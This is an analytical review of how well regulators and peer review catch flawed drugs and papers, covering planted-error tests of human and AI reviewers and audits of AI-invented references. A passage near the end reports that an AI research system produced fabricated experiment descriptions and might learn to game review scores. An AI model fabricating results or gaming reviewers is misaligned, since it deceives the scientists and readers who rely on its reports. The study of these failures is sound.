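Of the 25 deadly diseases in the 2015 version, 20 get a looser threshold than 2.5%, which means accepting weaker proof, and five get a stricter one. The threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. But for every disease except pancreatic cancer, liver cancer and cirrhosis, the best trial is larger than a conventional trial with 90% power, which would need 1,345 patients in each arm under the same assumptions. Missing a good drug does so much harm in this calculation that the power should be around 98%, and that takes more patients.

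The two halves in the formula reflect Montazerhodjat and Lo's assumption that a drug entering the trial is as likely to work as not, which is generous when most candidates fail. If only one in ten works, the same formula gives a threshold of about 4% for pancreatic cancer instead of 27.9%, and a trial with roughly 1,700 patients in each arm instead of 1,027. The severity of the disease still justifies some loosening of the threshold, but the 27.9% figure comes mostly from the assumed prior. The formula also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

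### Lower standards attract worse candidates

The prior can change too, because it depends on which drugs companies decide to test, and that depends on how easy it is to pass. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which companies know whether their drug works and the regulator doesn't. A trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average, so nobody does it and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing a useless drug earns $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

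In general, bluffing pays when the chance that a useless drug passes, multiplied by the profit from approval, is more than the trial costs. Bates and colleagues applied this to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with trials costing $50 million:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Average profit if approval is worth $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
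| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The last row is looser than the FDA's normal practice, although the agency has come close in extreme cases. The table assumes companies are more cynical than most are. They rarely know that a drug is useless, and a firm caught selling placebos would find its next approval harder to get. Still, it is hard to dispute that looser thresholds give companies more reason to test drugs that don't work. Bates and colleagues object that the case for thresholds of up to 30% ignores this effect. With a threshold of 27.9% and a $50 million trial, testing a placebo would pay whenever approval was worth more than about $180 million.

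Expensive trials therefore protect patients by discouraging companies from gambling, regardless of what the trials reveal. If reforms cut the cost of a trial from $50 million to $10 million, a company testing a placebo worth $10 billion on approval would go from breaking even to earning $40 million on average under the middle rule. A regulator that makes trials cheaper may need to tighten the threshold at the same time. A demanding regulator also gets more information because, as Carpenter points out, companies experiment more than they otherwise would when the regulator's standard is higher than their own.

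### Illustration 3: a rare side effect

If a side effect strikes a share *p* of patients, a trial with *n* people on the drug has a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of seeing at least one case. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, this gives the familiar 95% with 3,000 people, but only about 10% with 100. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients usually gives only half of them the drug, which brings the chance down to 78%. A quick rule for 95% is to divide three by the risk, so a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people. AI may help chemists design drugs with rarer side effects, but then it takes more people to see them.

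One case is enough only if the illness is so unusual that doctors suspect the drug. Suppose instead that 10 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack each year anyway and the drug raises that to 11. The extra risk is again 1 in 1,000, but a trial would need more than 160,000 patients on the drug, and as many on a placebo, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ordinary approval trials are far smaller. A slow approval process is therefore as likely to miss this kind of harm as a fast one, and researchers can find it only by following very large numbers of patients after approval.

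If the risk of a side effect is the same in every month of treatment, following 3,000 patients for one year is as likely to detect it as following 1,000 for three, so a company can save time by recruiting more patients. That doesn't work for side effects that develop slowly. Detecting those takes more time, but the time only helps while patients are taking the drug and somebody is recording what happens to them, so two years in a regulator's queue before the trial would not help.

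### When ambitious papers become cheap to write

In the first illustration, every paper gets the same number of hours. That is the best an editor can do when nobody can tell the papers apart. Editors usually have clues, though, including how much work went into a paper. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort needed to produce a plausible paper used to serve as a rough filter. AI has reduced that effort more than it has reduced the effort of checking.

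*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) turns this idea into a full model of peer review. Researchers know the quality of their ideas and choose the *scope* of their papers, meaning how much they attempt in each one. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers, who give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more science. The editor tries to use those hours to produce as much *verified knowledge* as possible, meaning the scientific contribution that review can be expected to confirm.

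Scope is informative as long as weak researchers find it too expensive to copy strong ones. They don't copy if

gain from the treatment that ambitious papers receive ≤ extra cost of writing an ambitious paper.

Suppose the treatment editors give ambitious papers is worth ten weeks of work to a weak researcher, but an ambitious paper takes her 15 weeks longer to write. She won't write one. If AI cuts the extra time to three weeks, she will, and the editor can no longer infer much about a researcher's ability from a paper's scope.

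The editor has two ways to respond, and both waste reviewers' time. She can demand papers of even broader scope from strong researchers, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that keeping the reward for ambitious papers fixed eventually requires more reviewer hours than any finite supply can provide. Or she can make copying less tempting by shrinking the reward, which means examining strong papers less deeply and weak ones more deeply than their scientific value warrants.

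Beyond some level of technology, a given number of reviewer hours never yields more verified knowledge as writing gets easier, and may yield less. When their time achieves less, reviewers offer fewer hours, which makes the loss bigger. In one version of the model, where 1% more reviewer time produces 0.5% more verified knowledge, this cut in hours makes the loss a third larger. The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart, or it can continue indefinitely.

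The model fixes the number of researchers, so these results don't depend on a flood of papers. They also don't depend on reviewers getting worse. If the editor could see the quality of each idea directly, making papers easier to write would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it.

Achim's worked example uses the same kind of curve as the first illustration, but for the chance of confirming a *good* idea. That chance is 1 − e^(−λ*r*), where *r* is the depth of review and λ is how quickly evidence turns up. Reviewers never confirm a bad idea, however little time they spend on it. The error in this example is therefore that sound work remains unconfirmed, which is closer to a false rejection than a false approval. A journal that lets through 905 flawed papers has a different problem, and a real journal could easily have both.

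Some evidence suggests that the signal is weakening. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing goes with a lower chance of later publication among papers written with the help of language models, but a higher chance among papers that people wrote themselves. This finding concerns prose style, though, which is much easier to fake than scope.

### Which remedies help

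In Achim's model, verified knowledge increases when checking takes less work, for example because software tests calculations, code or formal proofs. It also increases when the editor has better information before review begins, provided that authors can't manipulate that information. In both cases, reviewers respond by offering at least as much time as before. The first change saves reviewer hours and the second directs them better, so a journal could use both.

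Fees can also replace the effort that writing used to require, but only if they rise with the scope of the paper. With a flat fee, a weak researcher pays the same to copy an ambitious paper as a modest one, so the fee affects only whether people submit at all. Most journals that charge have a flat fee. Having authors pay reviewers for their time would go further, because authors would then bear the full cost of having a long paper checked. But a journal can count hours more easily than it can measure care, and hourly pay gives reviewers no particular reason to be thorough.

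If each author may submit only a few papers a year, authors have to pick their best ones, using knowledge that the editor lacks. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares quotas with fees that produce the same reviewing load. Neither is always better, because a quota is too rigid for someone who has an unusually good year, while a fee can shut some authors out altogether.

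Achim assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to review, an important assumption that favours his model's gloomy conclusion. He treats better checking tools as a separate remedy, although the AI systems that help with writing may well help with checking too. The assumption looks weakest in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and stronger in fields where checking means repeating an experiment. He also assumes that researchers know how good their ideas are and that editors can judge scope without effort. He doesn't estimate the point at which the decline begins, so we can't use the model to tell whether science has reached it.

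Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, look at polish instead of scope. In their model authors divide their time between substance and presentation. If polish does no other harm than taking up that time, a journal gets more substantive work out of authors than an automated checking service would only if

reviewers' reward for polish ÷ reviewers' reward for substance < κ/ρ.

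Here κ is the effort polishing takes, and ρ measures how much polishing interferes with real work. When AI lowers κ, reviewers who have always slightly overrated good writing can start doing harm without changing their behaviour. But if polishing takes authors almost no time, ρ also falls, and the problem may disappear.

Bichler and Gopal add that a gradual rise in flawed papers makes a journal's credibility collapse suddenly once the rise passes a certain point. Acceptance is valuable only if readers believe that accepted papers are good. As more flawed papers get in, acceptance becomes less valuable and good authors submit less, which raises the flawed share further. In the first illustration, readers who knew that the flawed share had risen from 3.9% to 9.1% would have reason to discount everything the journal published.

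### Flaws that somebody has hidden

The formula in the first illustration works only if every hour of review has the same chance of finding the flaw. That is a fair approximation for honest errors, since nobody chose where to make them, but a deceiver puts the falsehood where reviewers don't look, such as in raw data they never ask to see.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 flawed papers are deceptive in this way and the other 80 contain honest errors. If reviewers spend ten hours on each paper, 29 of the papers with honest errors and all 20 deceptive ones pass. At 20 hours, only 11 papers with honest errors pass, but all 20 deceptive ones still do, and no amount of extra reading would catch them. If AI halves the number of papers with honest errors, the deceptive share of the flawed papers that pass at ten hours rises from 40% to 58%. Researchers can therefore infer little about the detection of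 deceptive papers from a rate measured on honest mistakes.

Deception also makes the other two calculations unreliable. If one in twenty companies with a useless drug fabricated a positive result, the effective false-positive rate would rise from 2.5% to 7.4%. With a 10% prior probability that a drug works, a positive result would then be correct only 55% of the time, down from 78%. And if a company doesn't record side effects, expanding its trial from 3,000 people to 30,000 won't reveal any.

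The published models mostly leave out deliberate deception. The companies in Bates and colleagues' model gamble on luck but report their data honestly, and the researchers in Achim's model want reviewers to confirm a real contribution. Ma comes closer, warning that paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, will exploit any system that rewards plausible work and makes checking it laborious. More capable AI doesn't remove that incentive, and it could also let a deceiver test a draft on an AI reviewer again and again until it flags no problems.

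To catch deceivers, reviewers have to look in places the deceivers can't predict. Suppose inspectors demand the raw data behind one paper in ten, chosen at random, and always recognise a fake. They would catch only two of the 20 deceptions directly. But cheating would, on average, leave anyone worse off who stood to lose more than nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by getting through.

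## Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure a detection rate directly by putting mistakes into a manuscript, sending it to reviewers who don't know where the mistakes are, and counting how many they report. Medical journals were testing their own reviewers this way in the 1990s, and computer scientists now use the method on AI reviewers.

### What human reviewers catch

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and sent the write-up to reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, altered a real paper that a general medical journal had accepted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, doctored three published papers and sent them to the same *BMJ* reviewers, several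 months apart.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | About 200 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major ones |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major ones |

A reviewer working alone therefore finds roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors. Reviewers missed many basic ones. In Baxt's experiment, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. At the *BMJ*, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which can ruin a trial on its own. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the *BMJ* experiment, reports that more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the rest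 did.

Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may try harder than usual, or less hard. Godlee's team did not tell one group about the experiment and sent them the paper in the journal's normal way. That group's results did not differ significantly from the others'. Volunteers may also be better reviewers than average. Only 48% of the *BMJ* reviewers whom Schroter's team assessed took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed.

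These averages count errors, but an editor needs to know how many flawed papers reviewers stop, and reviewers do better on that measure. In the *BMJ* trial, 70% of those who stayed and 58% of those who dropped out recommended rejecting the first paper. Some may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject it. But the paper had nine major errors, which gave them nine chances to find one. If a paper has a single serious flaw of average difficulty, about seven in ten reviewers will miss it.

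Journals use several reviewers partly for this reason. If each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, three working independently will catch 66%. But some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose reviewers find a third of the errors 70% of the time and the rest only 10% of the time. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers will catch only about half, because they mostly find the same easy errors. The imaginary journal in the first illustration caught 63% of its flawed papers. A real one would probably do a little worse with papers that have one serious flaw each.

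### Training, blinding and time

Schroter's team gave some reviewers a day-long workshop and others a self-teaching package. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months after the training, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Longer training might do more. One study in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* found that reviewers with a background in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, though they may also have differed from other reviewers in other ways.

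Reviewers in Godlee's experiment found about two of the eight weaknesses whether or not they knew who had written the paper, and whether or not they had to sign their reports. But reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had half the odds of recommending rejection.

None of the three experiments assigned reviewers different amounts of time, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would find with an extra hour, but the *BMJ* trial offers a hint. Trained reviewers took 117 minutes on average and untrained ones 108, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet for a while the trained reviewers found nearly one more major error each. All the groups then spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones and found no fewer errors, although the third paper may have been easier.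 Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more than a few extra minutes. The *BMJ* gave reviewers three weeks for about two hours' work, and the remaining time did not help them find errors. The trial did not test what they would find in a ten-hour review.

### AI reviewers on the same test

Four teams published tests of AI reviewers in 2026. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, made three doctored copies of each paper. Each copy had one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one more general error, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. They also kept a clean copy to count false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers, some by deleting information. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight fields, from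 econometrics to genomics.

The fourth team used natural errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, took faulty proofs and equations from SPOT, a collection of papers whose mistakes had led to corrections or retractions.

| Test | Papers | Errors | Found by the best system | Found by all systems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
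| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics, 15 in machine learning | 357 planted | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | – |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 planted | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | Planted, of four kinds | 72% | 83% (six models) |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 in mathematics and computer science | 29 natural | 90% | – |

The best systems find at least twice the share of errors that a human reviewer does. The comparison is indirect because the people were reading medical trials with different errors, but the gap is large, and companies have upgraded their models since most of these tests. The 90% figure needs more caution than the others because Google's researchers were testing their own tool, and a model may have been trained on public notices about the papers. Zubeldia's team avoided the second problem by using papers that appeared after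 every model's training data ended.

Not every AI reviewer does this well. When Zubeldia's team used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report, the models found between 12% and 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Two small models that other developers had tuned for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. In Litvak's test, a commercial service called Reviewer3 caught 30 of 100 errors, while GPT-5.5, a general model, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper.

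### Does more work find more errors?

With AI it is easy to vary how much work goes into a review. One call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 natural errors in Jayaram's test. The Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 26. It splits a paper into sections and sends each to a separate reviewing agent, using more computation on the difficult ones. It then merges the reports and checks them against web searches.

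But extra computation doesn't always help. Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers and found nothing new. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason for longer raised the number of errors it caught from 66 to 71, but the same setting lowered the older GPT-5.4's count from 60 to 56. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences of a few errors.

How the reviewer uses the time seems to matter more. Zubeldia's team gave Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, either a one-sentence request or detailed instructions. With the short request, it just read the paper and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With the detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to recalculate the numbers and found 61%. Even then, it never looked up a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. SKEPTHICAL, the team's own system, has to open the cited papers,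 and it caught 47%. On machine learning papers, the compulsory lookup gave no advantage, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

These results support the idea that examination is what catches errors, but they also show that examination can be fast. A journal could add several hours of machine checking to every paper without noticeably lengthening a 13-week wait.

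### False alarms

False alarms waste editors' time and can get good papers rejected. Most of the stronger systems in Zubeldia's test raised few of them. SKEPTHICAL made 106 criticisms of the clean astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly wrong. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A panel of AI models made most of these judgements, and the only human check was limited to whether reviewers had found the planted errors in one paper.

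SKEPTHICAL also made about seven criticisms of each paper without planted errors, and few of these criticisms were clearly wrong. Ordinary papers have plenty of small faults, so an editor can't reject every paper that an AI reviewer criticises. The number of comments gives some indication of a paper's quality. In Nguyen's study, the best system wrote an average of 22 comments on weak conference papers and 16 on strong ones. When given one weak and one strong paper, it made more comments on the weak one 83% of the time.

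Authors who used the tools were less impressed by their accuracy. Google offered its assistant to authors before the computer science conferences STOC and ICML. More than 90% of survey respondents found it helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of the ICML respondents said it had found a significant gap in their theory. Respondents may have been unusually pleased or annoyed, but some authors evidently had to sort good objections from bad ones.

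Combining systems makes the sorting harder. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and some were probably about real faults in the original papers. An editor who spent only a minute on each comment would need six hours per paper, longer than the four hours a typical human reviewer spends on a first review.

### Which errors the machines miss

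The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. For one of them, he removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with details of their pre-registration (a plan filed before the study). Without those, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

This weakness matters because many of the problems journals fix are missing information. Another study in the 1997 abstracts examined 206 changes that reviewers and editors made to seven papers at *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They made 46% of the changes because the manuscript gave too little information, and only 7% because something was inaccurate. The sample is small, but a tool that is good at spotting wrong numbers and poor at noticing gaps would have missed many of the problems behind these changes.

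AI reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. The six models in Nguyen's test individually found between 33% and 72% of the errors. If their misses had been unrelated, fewer than 1% of the errors would have escaped all six, but about 17% did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Litvak is right that adding a second and third system brings large gains, but the gains stop while many errors are still undetected.

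Human reviewers raise the same points less often than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, and pairs of human reviewers in 3.1%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important and well supported. The difference in overlap suggests that replacing three people with three AI systems would lose more than the individual detection rates imply, although low overlap is not always good, since reviewers who picked their complaints at random would also rarely agree.

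### People and AI reviewing together

The largest randomised trial of AI help for reviewers took place in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It covered more than 20,000 reviews, and an AI system gave suggestions on 43% of them after they were submitted, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). The system was meant to make reviews clearer and more useful to authors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that reviewers who revised their reviews after seeing the suggestions added an average of 80 words. Longer and clearer reviews are not evidence that reviewers caught more mistakes.

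AAAI, another AI conference, went further and gave each of the 22,977 main submissions to its 2026 meeting an AI review alongside the human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Authors and reviewers who answered the organisers' survey preferred the AI reviews on several points, including technical accuracy, but the survey did not measure whether the conference accepted fewer unsound papers. The organisers also planted errors in published papers and found that their system caught significantly more of them than the underlying model did alone.

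The journal *NEJM AI* has a "Fast Track" that combines human and AI review. If AI reports let its editors skip the search for outside reviewers, most of the time saved will be waiting time, because that search takes up so much of an ordinary review. The editors could test whether the Fast Track misses errors that ordinary review catches by sending the same manuscripts with planted errors through both and comparing the results.

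### When the text is consistent but untrue

In all the planted-error tests, reviewers looked for something wrong or missing in a manuscript. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that this kind of checking can't solve. The team's AI system starts from an existing paper and its code, runs experiments until it beats the original result, and writes a new paper. An automated reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the best earlier system. But the risks the team lists from development include fabricated descriptions, which are hard to detect, and the possibility that a system will learn to game review scores.

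A reviewer who sees only the text can't tell that a control experiment never took place if the manuscript gives plausible results for it, because the methods, tables and conclusions can all agree. Miyai's team could look for such inventions because it had the code and the results. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated reviews can also be lenient or open to manipulation, even when they read well.

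Repeating the work in a paper can reveal problems that are missed when reading it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. This method works best in fields where the whole experiment is a calculation, and it usually requires the authors' data and code.

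### Planted errors and real decisions

The score depends largely on which errors the researcher chooses to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly all of the errors, so he made them harder. His 71% therefore partly reflects how hard he chose to make them. The severity of planted errors also varies between studies. The mildest errors in Zubeldia's set include typos, while *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses only errors that undermine a paper's key claims.

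The mix of planted errors affects a tool's score as much as their difficulty does. If a tool catches 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions, it scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. In a field where real papers have four omissions for every wrong number, the same tool would catch only 32% of the errors. Nobody knows the real mix, because counting natural errors requires a reviewer who finds them all.

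Using natural errors solves only part of the problem. SPOT includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked by hand 316 possible mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in 60 published papers. This let them count the tool's false alarms, but not the errors it had missed. To estimate those, they planted 90 errors in 15 papers.

Human readers may do much worse outside these experiments. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an exercise in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so each found about two on average. But small inconsistencies are easier to overlook than biased randomisation, and some may not have mattered.

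Measuring what reviewers find, however accurately, would not give a journal's detection rate, because reviewers only advise the editor. Among 2,220 reviews of 770 manuscripts at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 49% of the recommendations matched the editor's decision, according to the 1997 abstracts. Agreement between reviewers and editors was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Editors see several reports and also consider whether a paper is new or interesting enough to publish. They may turn down a flawed paper because it is dull, or accept one after a reviewer has pointed out the flaw.

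## What happens when AI output meets existing checks

Studies that plant errors test what reviewers find in a few prepared papers. Since about 2023, real AI-assisted papers and code have been going through ordinary checks, and researchers have begun to study what got through.

### More submissions, few extra reviews

Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, received more than 4.2 million article submissions in 2025, up from 3.5 million the year before. Springer Nature received 3.1 million, a rise of more than 30%, and arXiv's total grew by 14.3% to 284,486, according to figures Achim takes from their reports. For most of the twentieth century, scientific publication grew by about 4 to 6% a year.

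Submissions have since grown faster. In *Is Growth Always Good News?*, Dahl (2026) reports that journals on ScholarOne, the submission system he runs, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the previous year. Submissions grew by 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. This pattern would fit people sending low-effort AI papers to journals with little screening, but Dahl points out that it also fits honest growth in new fields and countries. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that AI plays a part. They estimated that researchers produced 24 to 89% more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on the field and the researcher.

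Reviewing has not kept up. ScholarOne's journals have more than doubled the number of review invitations they send since 2018, while the share that people accept fell from 43% to 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). The number of reviews people agree to do has therefore stayed about the same. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% over roughly the same period, so the average reviewer agreed to about a third fewer. AI can't have started this decline, because at six ecology and evolution journals the share of invitations that led to a finished review had already dropped from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

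So the assumption of fixed reviewer hours in the first illustration looks about right. But editors now reject more papers at the desk, without asking a reviewer, instead of spreading those hours ever more thinly as the imaginary journal did. In Dahl's figures, desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions grew by 43%. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

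Dahl reads the desk rejections as a rough sign that quality is falling. But editors could equally be rejecting decent papers because they can't find reviewers. If Kusumegi's team is right that polished writing is no longer a sign of good work in AI-assisted papers, editors also have worse clues to quality than they used to when they decide quickly.

Reviewers also use AI: 53% said so in Silverchair's survey, most of them without guidance from the publisher. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-generated reviews rose from almost none before 2022 to about 20% at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications* in 2025. It also cites a study which found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores and raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance. These findings don't necessarily mean that AI makes reviewing worse. In tests with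 planted errors, the best AI reviewers did better than people, but AI did badly when given a one-line request, as a hurried reviewer might give it.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. These errors are convenient for studying checks because an outsider can find out whether a cited paper exists, even long after publication.

The best-known case comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting. Its program flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and employees then checked each one. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 bad references. They came from 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five reviewers, according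 to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

Some of these references are obviously fake. One lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and two others as "Firstname Lastname and Others". At least 13 of the 100 are in a single paper. A reviewer who had read the reference lists would have noticed several immediately, so presumably nobody read them. Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, first reported the references on 21 January 2026. By then the authors had known for about four months that their papers were accepted, and had already presented them.

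GPTZero has a product to sell, and its list is slightly too inclusive. One entry is a real paper cited with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. But academic researchers have also found invented references elsewhere. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references that matched nothing in the databases, and the researchers checked those by hand. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) counted 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

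The largest check of medical papers for invented references appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 of the articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. The yearly rates below are from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

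| Papers | Checked by | Earlier share with an invented reference | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Shmatko and colleagues | – | 1.1% (2025) |
| EMNLP | Sakai and colleagues | 0.4% (2024) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Computing education symposium | Denny and colleagues | – | 2.3% (2026) |
| PubMed Central | Topaz's team | 0.04% (2023) | 0.4% (early 2026) |

We can't tell from the table whether EMNLP's reviewers are worse than those of medical journals, because each team searched differently. The rise over time is better supported, since Sakai's and Topaz's teams each used a single method for every year they studied.

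When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. They probably didn't know about the problems in many of these papers, and some had been published only weeks earlier.

### What moderators and journals catch

Lists of bad references in accepted papers don't give a detection rate, because they leave out the papers that reviewers stopped. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving one. Zhao's team searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in large databases, then on Google Scholar. Some titles never match, usually because of a formatting slip or an obscure source. The share of unmatched titles was steady until late 2022 and then climbed. The team treats all unmatched references above the earlier rate as invented by AI, which gives an estimated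 146,932 invented references in 2025 across arXiv, two other preprint servers and PubMed Central.

The team also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These had about 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers, so moderators stop a disproportionate share of careless work. Yet 78.8% of the invented references got through. Moderators look for unsuitable papers and don't set out to check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons.

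Zhao's team followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The remaining 15% is an imperfect measure of how many invented references journals catch. The sample leaves out any paper that every journal rejected because of its references, which makes journals look worse than they are. But authors may have removed some of the invented references themselves, which would make journals look better than they are.

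Journals missed many errors that a program can find in seconds. Reviewers spend their few hours on methods and conclusions, and most trust authors to have read what they cite, so this doesn't show that journals miss 85% of serious scientific flaws.

### Searching harder finds more

Two of these audits produced very different figures. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of PubMed Central papers, while Zhao's team estimates 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone.

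Part of the gap exists because Topaz's team used only the archive's open-access collection. More of it probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz's group checked only those with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). That left out about 28 million of 125.6 million references. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the group skipped the references most likely to be false. Zhao's estimate has a weakness too, since the team assumed that ordinary bibliographic mistakes stayed at their old rate. But the team ignored errors in authors, journals and dates as long as the title was real, and it considers its total a lower bound.

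One Retraction Watch reader used a cruder method, searching reference lists for papers supposedly co-written by a Doe and a Smith, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles.

Any count of observed errors depends on both how many errors exist and how hard somebody looked. A field with no known errors may be careful, or nobody may have checked. Invented references are the easiest errors to count. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called them "low-hanging fruit". He worries more about AI-written citations that point to real papers but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which no one can yet detect on a large scale.

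### Carelessness or deception?

Most invented references look like honest errors, though a false reference alone doesn't show whether its author knew it was false. In Topaz's data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz thinks many of their authors failed to check what an AI tool gave them. Zhao's team also found the false references spread thinly over many papers, with little growth in the number of papers where most references are false. But one article in Topaz's set had 18 apparently invented references out of 30, and paper mills may account for other cases.

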